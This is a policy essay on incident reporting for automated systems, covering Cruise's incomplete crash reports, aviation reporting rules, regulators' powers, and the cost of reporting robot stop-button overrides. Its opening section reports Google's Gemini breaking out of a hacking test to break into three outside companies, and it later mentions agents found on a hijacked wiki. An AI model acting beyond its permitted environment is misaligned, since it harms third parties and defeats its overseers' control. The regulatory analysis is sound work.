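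### Google's reasons for saying nothing

Companies sometimes fully understand an event but decide that it doesn't need disclosing. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during hacking tests run by the security firm Irregular. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Google publicly confirmed the break-ins on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

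The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, but does not give the date. Google thought public disclosure was unnecessary because the model had caused no damage and had stopped when it discovered its mistake, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bug bounty invites people to look for flaws, and these three had not invited Gemini.

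It matters that the model stopped, and a regulator might well have decided that nothing more was needed. But Google was judging the conduct of its own product. According to CNA, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. A clear reporting trigger would take that decision away from the company, although somebody would still have to check that it complied.

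### What Cruise left out

The best-documented case of misleading reports about an automated vehicle involved Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. The incident was not an override, because the taxi had not disobeyed anyone.

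Cruise filed a crash report with NHTSA the next day, as the agency's standing order required. The report described the collision but not the dragging, and an update about ten days after the crash left it out too. The company's early account to journalists also ended when the car first stopped.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles met Cruise on October 3. The department later said that the video it saw there ended at the first stop, that it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and that it did not receive the full recording until October 13. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to show officials the full video and let them see the dragging for themselves. Internet problems had disrupted the video in some of the meetings, and the employees had not mentioned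 the dragging aloud, although more than 100 people at the company already knew about it.

| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of its driverless permits; no fine |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, and a plan to improve its reporting |
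| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

Cruise's fines come to just over $2.1 million. In the Justice Department's case, the company admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The suspension of its California permits cost it far more, because it took the driverless cars off the state's roads, and Cruise soon stopped them everywhere else. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles cited the danger of the cars as well as the misrepresentation, so it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had disclosed everything on October 3.

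Cruise's account of the collision was broadly accurate but incomplete, so asking companies to be truthful might not have been enough. A better rule would specify the period a report must cover. For a crash, this could run from 30 seconds before the first contact until rescuers have freed everyone involved, and the company would have to attach the recording. For an override, it could run from the instruction until the machine is at rest or a person has taken control.

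Operators may also report an event accurately but too late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had filed many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. The agency's standing order required companies to report within one or five days of learning of a crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. If so, the failure occurred between detection and reporting, since the cars had sent data that the company had not turned into reports. The agency planned an audit to check whether any reports were still missing or incomplete. No penalty or closing report appears to be public.

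### Denmark's bargain

In 2001 Denmark changed its aviation law to get more reports from air traffic controllers, who had risked punishment if they described their own mistakes. The new law made reporting compulsory and confidential. Controllers who reported an error within 72 hours could not be punished for it, but those who kept silent could be punished, as could anyone who broke the confidentiality.

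Naviair, the state company that runs Danish air traffic control, received about 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from about 15 the year before.

Danish controllers are very unlikely to have suddenly made 65 times as many mistakes, so the reform clearly brought in reports that people had previously withheld or not thought to file. But Denmark introduced the duty to report, the protection and the confidentiality together, and the new system also encouraged reports of smaller events, so the figures can't show how much each change contributed. The duty evidently did not stop people from reporting candidly.

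Like the FAA's promise to pilots, this bargain would probably suit staff better than companies, because a law cannot guarantee that hospitals will keep buying a manufacturer's robot.

### Fines, insiders and outsiders

Fines work only if the company expects somebody to find out. Suppose an honest report would cost a company *C* in lost business. If the company stays silent, it has a probability *p* of being discovered, in which case it loses *C* and also pays a fine *F*. Silence then costs it *p*(*C* + *F*) on average, so honest reporting is cheaper only if *F* is greater than *C*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If *C* is $10 million, the fine has to exceed $40 million when the chance of discovery is 20 percent, but only $2.5 million when the chance is 80 percent.

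Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh, from The Guardian, as saying of AI companies that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough" and that their leaders should be criminally liable. Raising the chance of discovery may be an alternative, since the expected penalty depends on that chance as well as on the size of the fine.

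Heavy fines can also make companies less willing to look for events. A reporting deadline usually runs from when a company learns of an event, so a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. OpenAI's review of its old runs did not help it in Australia, and a law that punished every event found this way would discourage other companies from doing the same. It makes more sense to require regular searches and to be lenient about the events they uncover.

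Employees often know things that regulators don't, as happened at Cruise. Under American law, people in the car industry who expose serious safety violations receive between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties collected, if the penalties exceed $1 million. In 2021 NHTSA gave more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. At those rates, an employee whose information led to Cruise's $1.5 million penalty could have received between $150,000 and $450,000. California's SB 53 offers no such reward, but it bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against safety staff who report certain dangers. Neither measure helps with events that nobody inside the company has noticed.

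Police, victims and auditors can catch some of the events that a company doesn't report, and their records can help estimate how many it leaves out. Suppose a company reports 60 overrides in a year, police officers independently record 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The company has reported 30 percent of the overrides that the police recorded. If it reported the overrides that the police missed at the same rate, its 60 reports are 30 percent of a total of about 200.

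This method assumes that being on one list does not make an event more likely to be on the other. But a car that blocks a fire engine will probably prompt both a police notice and a company report, while one that briefly ignores a hand signal may prompt neither. The true total would then be above 200. A regulator would still learn far more from the estimate than from the company's 60 reports alone, and the method requires only a second source of reports and enough detail to match reports of the same event.

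The police may not provide the second list for hospital robots. An auditor could instead do what the health inspectors did and compare the company's reports with its command logs and the hospital's records. For button presses, a computer could search a year of logs in an afternoon.

### Where protection should stop

Protection encourages candour, but it can also shelter a company that knew its product was dangerous and sold it anyway. Aviation law therefore protects honest mistakes but not the worst conduct. Denmark's immunity, for example, did not cover accidents, sabotage, or negligence due to alcohol or drugs.

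The EU's aviation reporting law, Regulation 376/2014, protects staff who report from punishment by their employers. Subject to national criminal law, it also limits state proceedings over unintentional violations that the state learns of only through a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or cases where someone has shown "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional care that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises aviation safety. A controller would keep them after misreading a label on a busy evening, but would probably lose them after leaving the desk while aircraft were converging.

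Australia is considering both parts of this arrangement for AI. According to Bot Mutiny, the government's review suggested protecting those who disclose incidents and near misses, on the model of the "Limited Use" rules in Australian cybersecurity law. Those rules restrict what agencies can do with information a company gives them, but they don't stop a regulator from acting on the same facts learned elsewhere. The review also asked the government to consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The protection would do little to encourage a company to report a near miss if the report could help prove that offence.

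A safe harbour for AI could reasonably protect the report while leaving the underlying logs open to investigators. It should apply only to prompt and complete reports, which would have excluded Cruise's. It should also stop protecting a manufacturer that keeps reporting the same fault without changing anything. A manufacturer deserves leniency the first time it reports a failed stop button, but by the fortieth such report it is disregarding an obvious risk.

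Borderline cases of gross negligence will be harder to judge for AI than for aviation. Courts can ask what a competent air traffic controller would have done, because there are thousands of controllers and decades of procedures to compare with. There is much less agreement about how much testing a competent developer does before updating the software in a hospital robot, so neither the company nor its regulator can yet be sure what counts as gross negligence.

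## What regulators see and what they do with it

Even a prompt and complete report from a robot manufacturer about a failed stop button will prevent injuries only if someone at the agency reads it, connects it with similar reports and can make the manufacturer act. Regulators differ widely in how well they can do this and in how much they let others see.

### One report's path through NHTSA

One of the incidents that led to Waymo's construction-zone recall happened on April 11, 2026. Waymo's internal safety committee began reviewing it and five other events nine days later, according to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May. Waymo took its cars off the freeways in May and says it voluntarily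 notified state and federal regulators.

The recall notice followed in June. NHTSA acknowledged it in a letter dated June 17, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), and asked Waymo to check the details because the agency was making them public. NHTSA therefore received and published the notice at about the same time, 67 days after the April 11 event. NHTSA's practice of publishing these notices is the only reason outsiders know that Waymo could not say which of two causes was responsible.

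A recall notice usually comes late in the process. Before that, staff in NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation sort through drivers' complaints, crash reports and news stories, and decide which patterns to pursue. In October 2025 they opened an evaluation of Waymo's school-bus violations after a media report about a car in Atlanta. No rule had required Waymo to report a violation that didn't involve a crash. On December 3 they sent the company *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to find out how widespread the problem was and whether similar incidents had occurred. A company that doesn't answer such a request can face fines. Waymo's recall notice arrived a week after the request.

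NHTSA can order a recall if a company refuses to start one, but it rarely has to. The possibility of an order probably explains many "voluntary" recalls.

### Who can read the reports?

NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives on automated vehicles, with some details removed. One record, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), describes a Waymo crash on a highway at 1:58 a.m. and includes the weather, the damage and Waymo's account. The last six characters of the vehicle number are hidden, which leaves 55 possible cars, and the submission date gives only the month. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the written account and the software version. Tesla did this for years, so a researcher could often learn that a Tesla had crashed but not how.

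Outsiders have still learned a good deal from these records. A paper from the California State Assembly counts 218 crashes with injuries in them since 2021, including 183 with minor injuries and seven with serious ones. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as it added cars, but that its crash rate per million miles is falling. The crash records don't include mileage, so calculating a rate requires mileage data from another source.

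European aviation shares its incident reports much less widely. Under Regulation 376/2014, member states send their occurrence reports to a central repository, which aviation authorities and accident investigators can search. A university that studies aviation safety may request information, but an authority decides each request individually and restricts how the university can use the information. The public mostly sees totals in annual safety reviews. This secrecy helps keep pilots and controllers willing to report their own mistakes.

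California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated information. These summaries may be vague, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed description of an incident would often identify the company. The first summary could be empty, as no breakout so far has clearly met the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

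The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and it creates no public database of incidents. A researcher can request documents under the EU's general access law, but that law has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a report exists. For example, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the European Commission, but Euractiv later reported that there was no such filing. If the Commission published just a list of the reports it received, with dates and company names, outsiders could check.

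Secrecy also makes the regulator's work harder. Neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed the agents on the wiki until outside researchers discovered them. This may not be unusual. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. People outside the company will find it harder to recognise a pattern if they cannot see earlier reports.

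| Reports | Who can read individual reports | What an outside researcher can learn |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash reports | Anyone, with some details withheld | How automated vehicles crashed, but nothing about harmless overrides |
| European aviation repository | Authorities and investigators; researchers on request | Patterns in a type of failure, if an authority agrees |
| SB 53 incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services and agencies it shares them with | Anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 |
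| EU AI Act incident reports | National authorities, the Commission and its AI Office | Whatever these bodies or the company choose to publish |

### How California learned of the freeway incidents

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, citing two incidents. On November 5, three cars drove into a construction zone on Route 101, and on November 6 another tried to pass the Highway Patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280 (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The department acted within six days of the first incident, although nobody had been hurt.

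None of the public accounts explains how the department learned of the incidents. The one on Interstate 280 was hard to miss, because several officers were present and passengers in another car filmed it. Police1 reports that the video drew more than 3.3 million views. The Highway Patrol could have told the department directly, or an officer could have issued a notice of noncompliance, but no account mentions either.

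It is less clear how the department heard about Route 101. Waymo may have reported the incident itself, as it says it did in the spring, or the road crew may have complained. The monthly reports for November were not due until December, and Waymo reported no collision that would have required a crash report. The department therefore seems to have acted on information that its regular reporting rules would not have provided in time.

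The department may also have seen only part of the problem. Its public statement described one recent incursion involving three cars, but Waymo later counted eleven closed-lane incidents that autumn. It is unclear how many of the eleven happened in California, or whether the department knew about the others.

The department could act quickly because Waymo needs its permit to operate. It only had to find that the cars posed an "imminent hazard", without proving that the software was defective or waiting for a crash. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that the order became public only on November 17, six days after it took effect.

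The Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025) describes a similar case from a year earlier, in which police officers in San Bruno watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn. They could not issue a ticket, so they told the company about the "glitch". If an officer issued a noncompliance notice today, the DMV would also learn of the incident.

California acted quickly but had not solved the problem. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes the department as saying the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" in response to similar incidents on May 18. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) adds that freeway rides resumed in late July, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Waymo describes its May pause as voluntary, so it is unclear how thoroughly the department checked the fix.

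This time, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the department will decide whether the evidence is sufficient. A list of software changes would be weak evidence, because the previous changes did not work well enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo will keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The department could therefore ask how many closures the test cars encountered and how many they tried to enter.

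### The AI Office's questions to OpenAI

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach got a slower response. Fischer and Presta, citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), write that the EU's AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

"Investigation" may overstate what has happened. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the office sent both companies requests for information about safety, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. It also reports that the office sent its first requests on August 29, some on nearly the same subjects, so the requests reported in October may be the same ones.

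The EU AI Office has considerable powers on paper. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the Act arranges them in sequence. The office can demand documents, and fine a company that does not respond or gives misleading answers. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* adds that officials may question company staff, and that employees and users can report suspected violations confidentially.

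The office has few people to use these powers. The Next Web put the enforcement unit at 36 people when the powers took effect in August. The whole office has around 125 staff, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, warns in the article that this is nowhere near enough. The office also has to pursue more than 30 companies about their training data.

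The Commission says the requests have already produced information, but its spokesman declined to give details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office asked useful questions or what it learned. No order against OpenAI appears to be public. The AI Office has to establish what a model did across two companies' networks, and whether the Act even applied to it. California's DMV had an easier question to answer, so the contrast does not show that California is the better regulator.

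### Two orders in Japanese airspace

A regulator can know almost everything about an event and still respond too late. On January 31, 2001, two Japan Airlines planes carrying 677 people between them were approaching each other over Japan. A trainee controller meant to tell one of them to descend, but gave the other's flight number. Both planes had an automatic collision-avoidance system, which tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The system told the crew the controller had mistakenly addressed to climb, but they continued to descend as he had ordered. The other crew followed the system's instruction to descend.

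The planes narrowly missed each other, but one dived so sharply at the last moment that about 100 people on board were hurt, some seriously.

The system only advised the pilots, so neither machine had overridden anyone. But the crew had received two conflicting instructions, and international procedures did not state clearly enough that the alert should take priority.

On July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane approached each other near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller told the airliner's crew to descend. The airliner's collision-avoidance system then issued an alert to climb, while the cargo plane's system issued an alert to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, the cargo crew followed their alert, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on both planes.

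Japan's investigators published their final report eleven days later. They recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, make clear that pilots must follow the alert. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, almost three years after the near collision in Japan.

A quicker rule change might not have prevented the collision. The Russian crew would also have needed new training, and there were other problems that night, including maintenance work that left the controller with reduced equipment. But the conflict had been obvious since January 2001, and it was clear even without a complete account of the trainee's mistake that pilots needed an order of priority. An interim instruction could have gone out while the investigation continued.

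### The device reports that surgeons could not see

From the late 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let manufacturers of certain medical devices send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of a separate report on each one. This spared its staff from reading thousands of nearly identical forms, but the summaries did not go into the public database that doctors and researchers used.

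In March 2019, Kaiser Health News reported that the public database had received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while the hidden summaries contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions. Surgeons use these staplers to close wounds inside the body, and one who looked up the device after a misfire would have seen less than 1% of the reports. The FDA warned doctors about staplers in March 2019, then ended the programme in June and released more than five million old reports.

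The agency had the reports, the legal power to act on them, and staff who understood the devices. Its staff may have already known about the stapler problem and been working on it. But nobody outside the agency could see how large the problem was and ask why the agency had not done more.

The mistake was to keep the periodic totals out of the public record, rather than to use them at all. A hospital choosing a robot to buy would benefit from knowing how often each model fails to stop when someone presses its stop button, and publishing those figures would not identify any nurse who had reported a failure.

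### Who has to respond?

In the successful responses, the regulator could obtain data without relying on the company's goodwill and could change what happened on the road or in the air. Within weeks of the 2014 Lufthansa flight, European and American regulators ordered airlines to adopt a new procedure. California could withdraw Waymo's permission to use freeways. ICAO, by contrast, sets standards through its member states and has no direct control over planes or pilots.

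Regulators need enough staff to use these powers. A small office can read a few serious reports carefully, but it will struggle if each one leads to a technical dispute with a company that employs far more engineers. The AI Office can draw on a panel of independent scientists, which should help more with technical questions than with daily follow-up.

The FDA's experience suggests that even staff and powers may not be enough if an agency can leave a warning unanswered. Aviation partly addresses this by requiring replies to safety recommendations. In the US, the Department of Transportation has 90 days to reply to a recommendation from the accident investigator. EU law gives recipients 90 days to explain what they will do, or why they will do nothing. Recipients can still give a bad answer, but other people can then criticise it.

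Lawmakers could give AI regulators a similar duty. For example, once three hospitals had reported that the same model of robot kept moving after staff pressed its stop button, the agency would have 90 days to publish its decision and reasons. The deadline would apply only to patterns of reports, because a small agency that had to answer every report would spend most of its time writing replies. If people were in immediate danger, the agency would need to act much sooner.

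### One event, several regulators

If a driverless taxi in San Francisco ignores an officer's signal and hits a patrol car, the DMV receives a collision report and perhaps a notice of noncompliance, while NHTSA receives a federal crash report. The police keep their own file, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service, may also ask for data. The crash report may omit the officer's signal, and the notice the software version. Anyone who wanted the whole story would have to match the records by time and place.

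The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a voluntary common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, so that countries can compare reports. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the framework uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires actual harm. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". Countries that wanted to compare overrides would need to include hazards, and probably add a field for the instruction the system did not follow.

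Few countries seem ready to exchange such reports. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that at most seven (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They relied on public information, so they may have missed confidential arrangements. They recommend coordinated reporting so that lessons from a failure found in one sector or region can help protect others.

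Even when agencies use a common form, they need permission to share the reports they receive. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services share reports with other state agencies and the federal government, but many confidentiality rules are stricter. Sharing can also undermine protected reporting if an agency promises not to punish the people who report to it, then forwards their reports to an agency that can. The restrictions on how agencies can use a report should therefore still apply after it is shared.

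Some improvements would not require agencies to share confidential details. The first agency to receive a report could give the event a number, which the company would have to quote in every later filing about it. The DMV and NHTSA would then at least know they were looking at the same crash.

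## What reporting costs and who pays

When a hospital robot ignores its stop button, reporting the incident costs money even if the robot hits nobody. The hospital has to save the logs, someone has to decide whether the event is reportable and write the report, and an official has to read it. Companies that complain about the burden of reporting usually mean all of this, while official estimates often include little more than the cost of writing the report.

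### Fixed costs and small operators

| Cost | What makes it rise | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs | The number of machines and how long the records must last | Provider or operator |
| Deciding whether an event qualifies | The number of events, including those nobody reports | The company with the duty to report |
| Filing | The number of reports | The same company |
| Following up | The number of reports that raise questions | The company and the regulator |
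| Legal exposure | How serious and how public the events are | The company and its insurer |
| Official review | The number of reports | Usually taxpayers |

A company pays some reporting costs before any incident happens. It needs a system that records commands, a written procedure, and someone who knows the rules, whether it files one report a year or fifty. Suppose these fixed costs come to $50,000 a year and each report costs another $250. A company with 1,000 robots and 200 reports a year would pay $100 per robot. A company with ten robots and two reports a year would pay $5,050 per robot, even though it files the same number of reports per robot.

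Deciding which events to report can take much longer than reporting them. The hypothetical hospital fleet had 7,300 undesigned non-compliance events a year, of which 37 were ignored stop commands. If an engineer spent ten minutes on each of the 7,300, the sorting would take about 1,200 hours, while filing 37 reports at two hours each would take 74. A trigger that a computer can check, such as a robot still moving two seconds after someone presses the stop button, would avoid most of the sorting.

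### NHTSA's $253 report

The most detailed official estimate of reporting costs for automated vehicles is in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing its crash-reporting order. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while the driver keeps watch. NHTSA expects 110 companies to file 9,574 reports a year. It assumes each report takes an hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computing manager. That time costs $252.58 per report in wages and benefits. The annual total is 19,208 hours, or about $2.4 million.

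Before NHTSA amended the order in 2025, it estimated that reporting would take 31,319 hours. The amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report the worst crashes, and removed the compulsory ten-day update. Companies no longer have to report some minor crashes, repeat what another company has reported, or file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Extending the deadline probably did little harm. Dropping the empty monthly reports, which California requires, did more, because a missing report now looks like a month without crashes.

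The amendment accounts for only part of the 39 percent reduction. NHTSA also assumed that companies had become more efficient with practice, an assumption the carmakers dispute.

Early estimates of how much time a reporting requirement will take can be far off. When NHTSA's reporting order began in June 2021, the agency expected it to take 12,539 hours a year. After five months of reports, it raised the estimate to 31,319 hours, partly because it had learned how many reports there were and how long they took (NHTSA, 2021). A government that required reports of AI overrides could easily make a similar mistake, since nobody has yet counted the overrides.

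The average of $252.58 is also based on two hours per report, whether the crash dented a bumper or killed someone. NHTSA expects its own analysts to spend 15 minutes on three quarters of the reports and two hours on the rest. If companies' work varied in the same proportion around the same average, a simple report would cost them about $92 and a difficult one about $735.

The estimate includes almost no fixed costs. NHTSA allows the whole industry two hours a year for new companies to set up accounts. It allows nothing for training, because it expects makers of automated vehicles to monitor all crashes anyway. That may be true of Waymo, but a hospital that has just bought its first delivery robot probably has no monitoring system.

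NHTSA's estimate also leaves out the time spent working out which crashes must be reported. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objects that its members must check every crash they hear about, not just the ones they report. Under an older reporting programme, manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. If each took half an hour to check against the crash order, that would add 9,000 hours, nearly half of NHTSA's total. The Alliance stands to benefit from a high figure, and many of those claims involve cars without the relevant systems. But its objection is sound, and it would apply even more to a rule about overrides, which are much more common than crashes.

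Even so, the cost per vehicle is small. The Alliance puts sales at about 15.7 million vehicles for the 2025 model year and says a driver-assistance system of this kind is available in roughly half of them. If carmakers passed on NHTSA's estimated cost of the driver-assistance reports to buyers of those vehicles, each would pay about 13 cents. If the true cost were ten times as high, each would pay $1.30.

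Some people asked NHTSA to collect near misses as well. It refused, partly because this would increase the burden, but it did not estimate by how much. A rough estimate for the hypothetical fleet of 200 hospital robots, using NHTSA's cost per report, shows that the cost of an event trigger depends almost entirely on how it is drafted. Reporting the 37 ignored stop commands would cost about $9,300 a year, or $47 per robot. Reporting all 365,000 non-compliance events would cost $92 million, and if officials read the reports at NHTSA's pace, the regulator would need about 120 full-time analysts for this one fleet.

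### A rule for 316,000 organizations

The United States is close to bringing a much larger reporting duty into effect. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require organizations in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and transport, to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. An ordinary software fault that made a robot ignore its stop button would not count, because the Act covers only incidents that threaten an information system "without lawful authority". The Act is still a useful guide to the cost of putting a whole economy's essential services under one reporting rule.

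Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* gives CISA's estimate that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations. In the proposal, published in April 2024, CISA expected them to file about 210,000 reports through 2033. CISA estimated the total cost at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion.

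That is about two reports for every three organizations over the whole period, so many would never file one but would still have to work out whether the rule applied to them and prepare to comply. Industry's share comes to about $6,650 per report, 26 times NHTSA's figure. The main reason for the gap is probably that CISA counted fixed costs that NHTSA left out. CISA expected industry to spend more on becoming familiar with the rule than on filing reports. A cyberattack may also be harder to describe than a crash.

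The final rule may cost less. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that many commenters asked for a narrower scope, less burden and closer alignment with other federal rules. CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline and sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that the review was still pending on November 11. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

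Much of the complaint is about overlap with other rules. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains that certain defence contractors would still have to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and public companies would still have to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* describes one way to do this, an exception for organizations that have already reported to another federal agency, if that agency has an agreement to share information with CISA.

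### One surgical robot, up to ten reports

Suppose a surgeon in an EU hospital presses stop and the robot's arm keeps moving for another second. Depending on the cause and the consequences, the event could require any of these reports:

| Who reports, and under which law | To whom | When it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, Medical Device Regulation | National device authority | The malfunction caused, or might have caused, death or a serious decline in health | Usually 15 days; 10 or 2 in the gravest cases |
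| Manufacturer, same regulation | National device authority | It corrects robots already in use for safety reasons | Normally before the correction |
| Hospital, national device law | National device authority | Some countries require hospitals to report suspected serious incidents | Varies |
| Hospital, NIS2 | Cybersecurity authority | A significant incident affected its network or systems | 24 hours, then 72 hours and a month |
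| Hospital, Critical Entities Resilience Directive | National authority | The state has classed the hospital as critical, and the event could significantly disrupt care | 24 hours |
| Hospital, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Data protection authority | Somebody gained access to patient data or lost it | 72 hours |
| Hospital, national workplace law | Labour inspectorate or insurer | The arm injured a member of staff | Varies |
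| Hospital, AI Act, from August 2028 | Manufacturer, then the authorities | A serious incident | Immediately |
| Manufacturer, AI Act, from August 2028 | Market surveillance authority | Only an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, since device law covers injuries | 15 days |
| Provider of a general-purpose model, AI Act | AI Office | Its model controlled the arm, and serious harm followed | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |

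If the patient is unhurt and the cause is an ordinary software fault, the manufacturer probably owes the first report, and the second if it updates its other robots. The hospital may also owe one. Ten reports would be due only in the rare case that an intruder broke into the hospital's network, stole patient records and made the robot hurt both a patient and a nurse.

Most of these reports would not be duplicates, because each authority needs different facts. A data protection authority needs to know whose records the intruder took, but not how far the robot's arm moved. The hospital would still waste effort describing the same facts on several forms. A harder problem is that it may have to decide within 24 hours whether to notify the cybersecurity authority, before anyone knows whether the cause was an intruder, a network failure or the robot's software. A cautious hospital will therefore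 file some reports that turn out to be unnecessary.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal for incident reports, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A hospital could use it to file the reports due under NIS2, the GDPR and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The portal would also take some reports required of banks and digital identity services. The hospital would still have to meet each law's reporting requirements, and the manufacturer would still file its device report separately. The package's AI provisions became law in July 2026, but the portal was in a separate proposal, which does not appear to have been adopted.

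### Do reports invite lawsuits?

NHTSA's and CISA's estimates don't include the cost of litigation, which may be what companies fear most. Adam Thierer thinks reports could lead to lawsuits, whereas Caroline Jeanmarie expects a record of reporting to help a company defend itself. Thierer also told Bloomberg Government that a reporting requirement would have little chance of being adopted if it exposed companies to lawsuits.

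If an override harms no one, there is at first no injured person to sue the company. But if the same fault later injures someone, the victim's lawyers may be able to use the report to prove that the company knew about it. In the United States, lawyers can usually demand a company's internal emails and logs during a lawsuit, and these may prove the same thing without the report. The report adds most to the risk if it is public, since an injured person may learn from it that others had the same problem. A record of reporting may help the company's defence, but following the rules does not guarantee that a court will find that the company was careful.

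Staying silent also carries a legal risk once there is a duty to report. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal appeals court let a patient sue a manufacturer for failing to tell the FDA about problems with its pain pump. Other appeals courts have rejected similar claims, so this risk depends on where the patient sues.

Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk of reporting without hiding the facts. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages but leaves the factual evidence available, and a safe harbour for AI reports could work similarly. Nobody seems to have measured how often incident reports lead to lawsuits or help defeat them, so it is hard to know how much companies would gain from this protection.

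### Cheaper ways to report

A company could have its software file reports automatically. For example, if a robot moved for more than two seconds after a stop command, the software could send the time, place, software version and recording. Each extra report would cost the company almost nothing, but it would have to pay to build the system, which again is harder for small companies. Automatic filing would also miss any command the robot failed to register, unless the stop button had its own recorder. Sidhu and colleagues warn that staff must sort and check large volumes of automatic alerts. If the software sent every alert to the regulator, taxpayers would pay for this work instead of the company.

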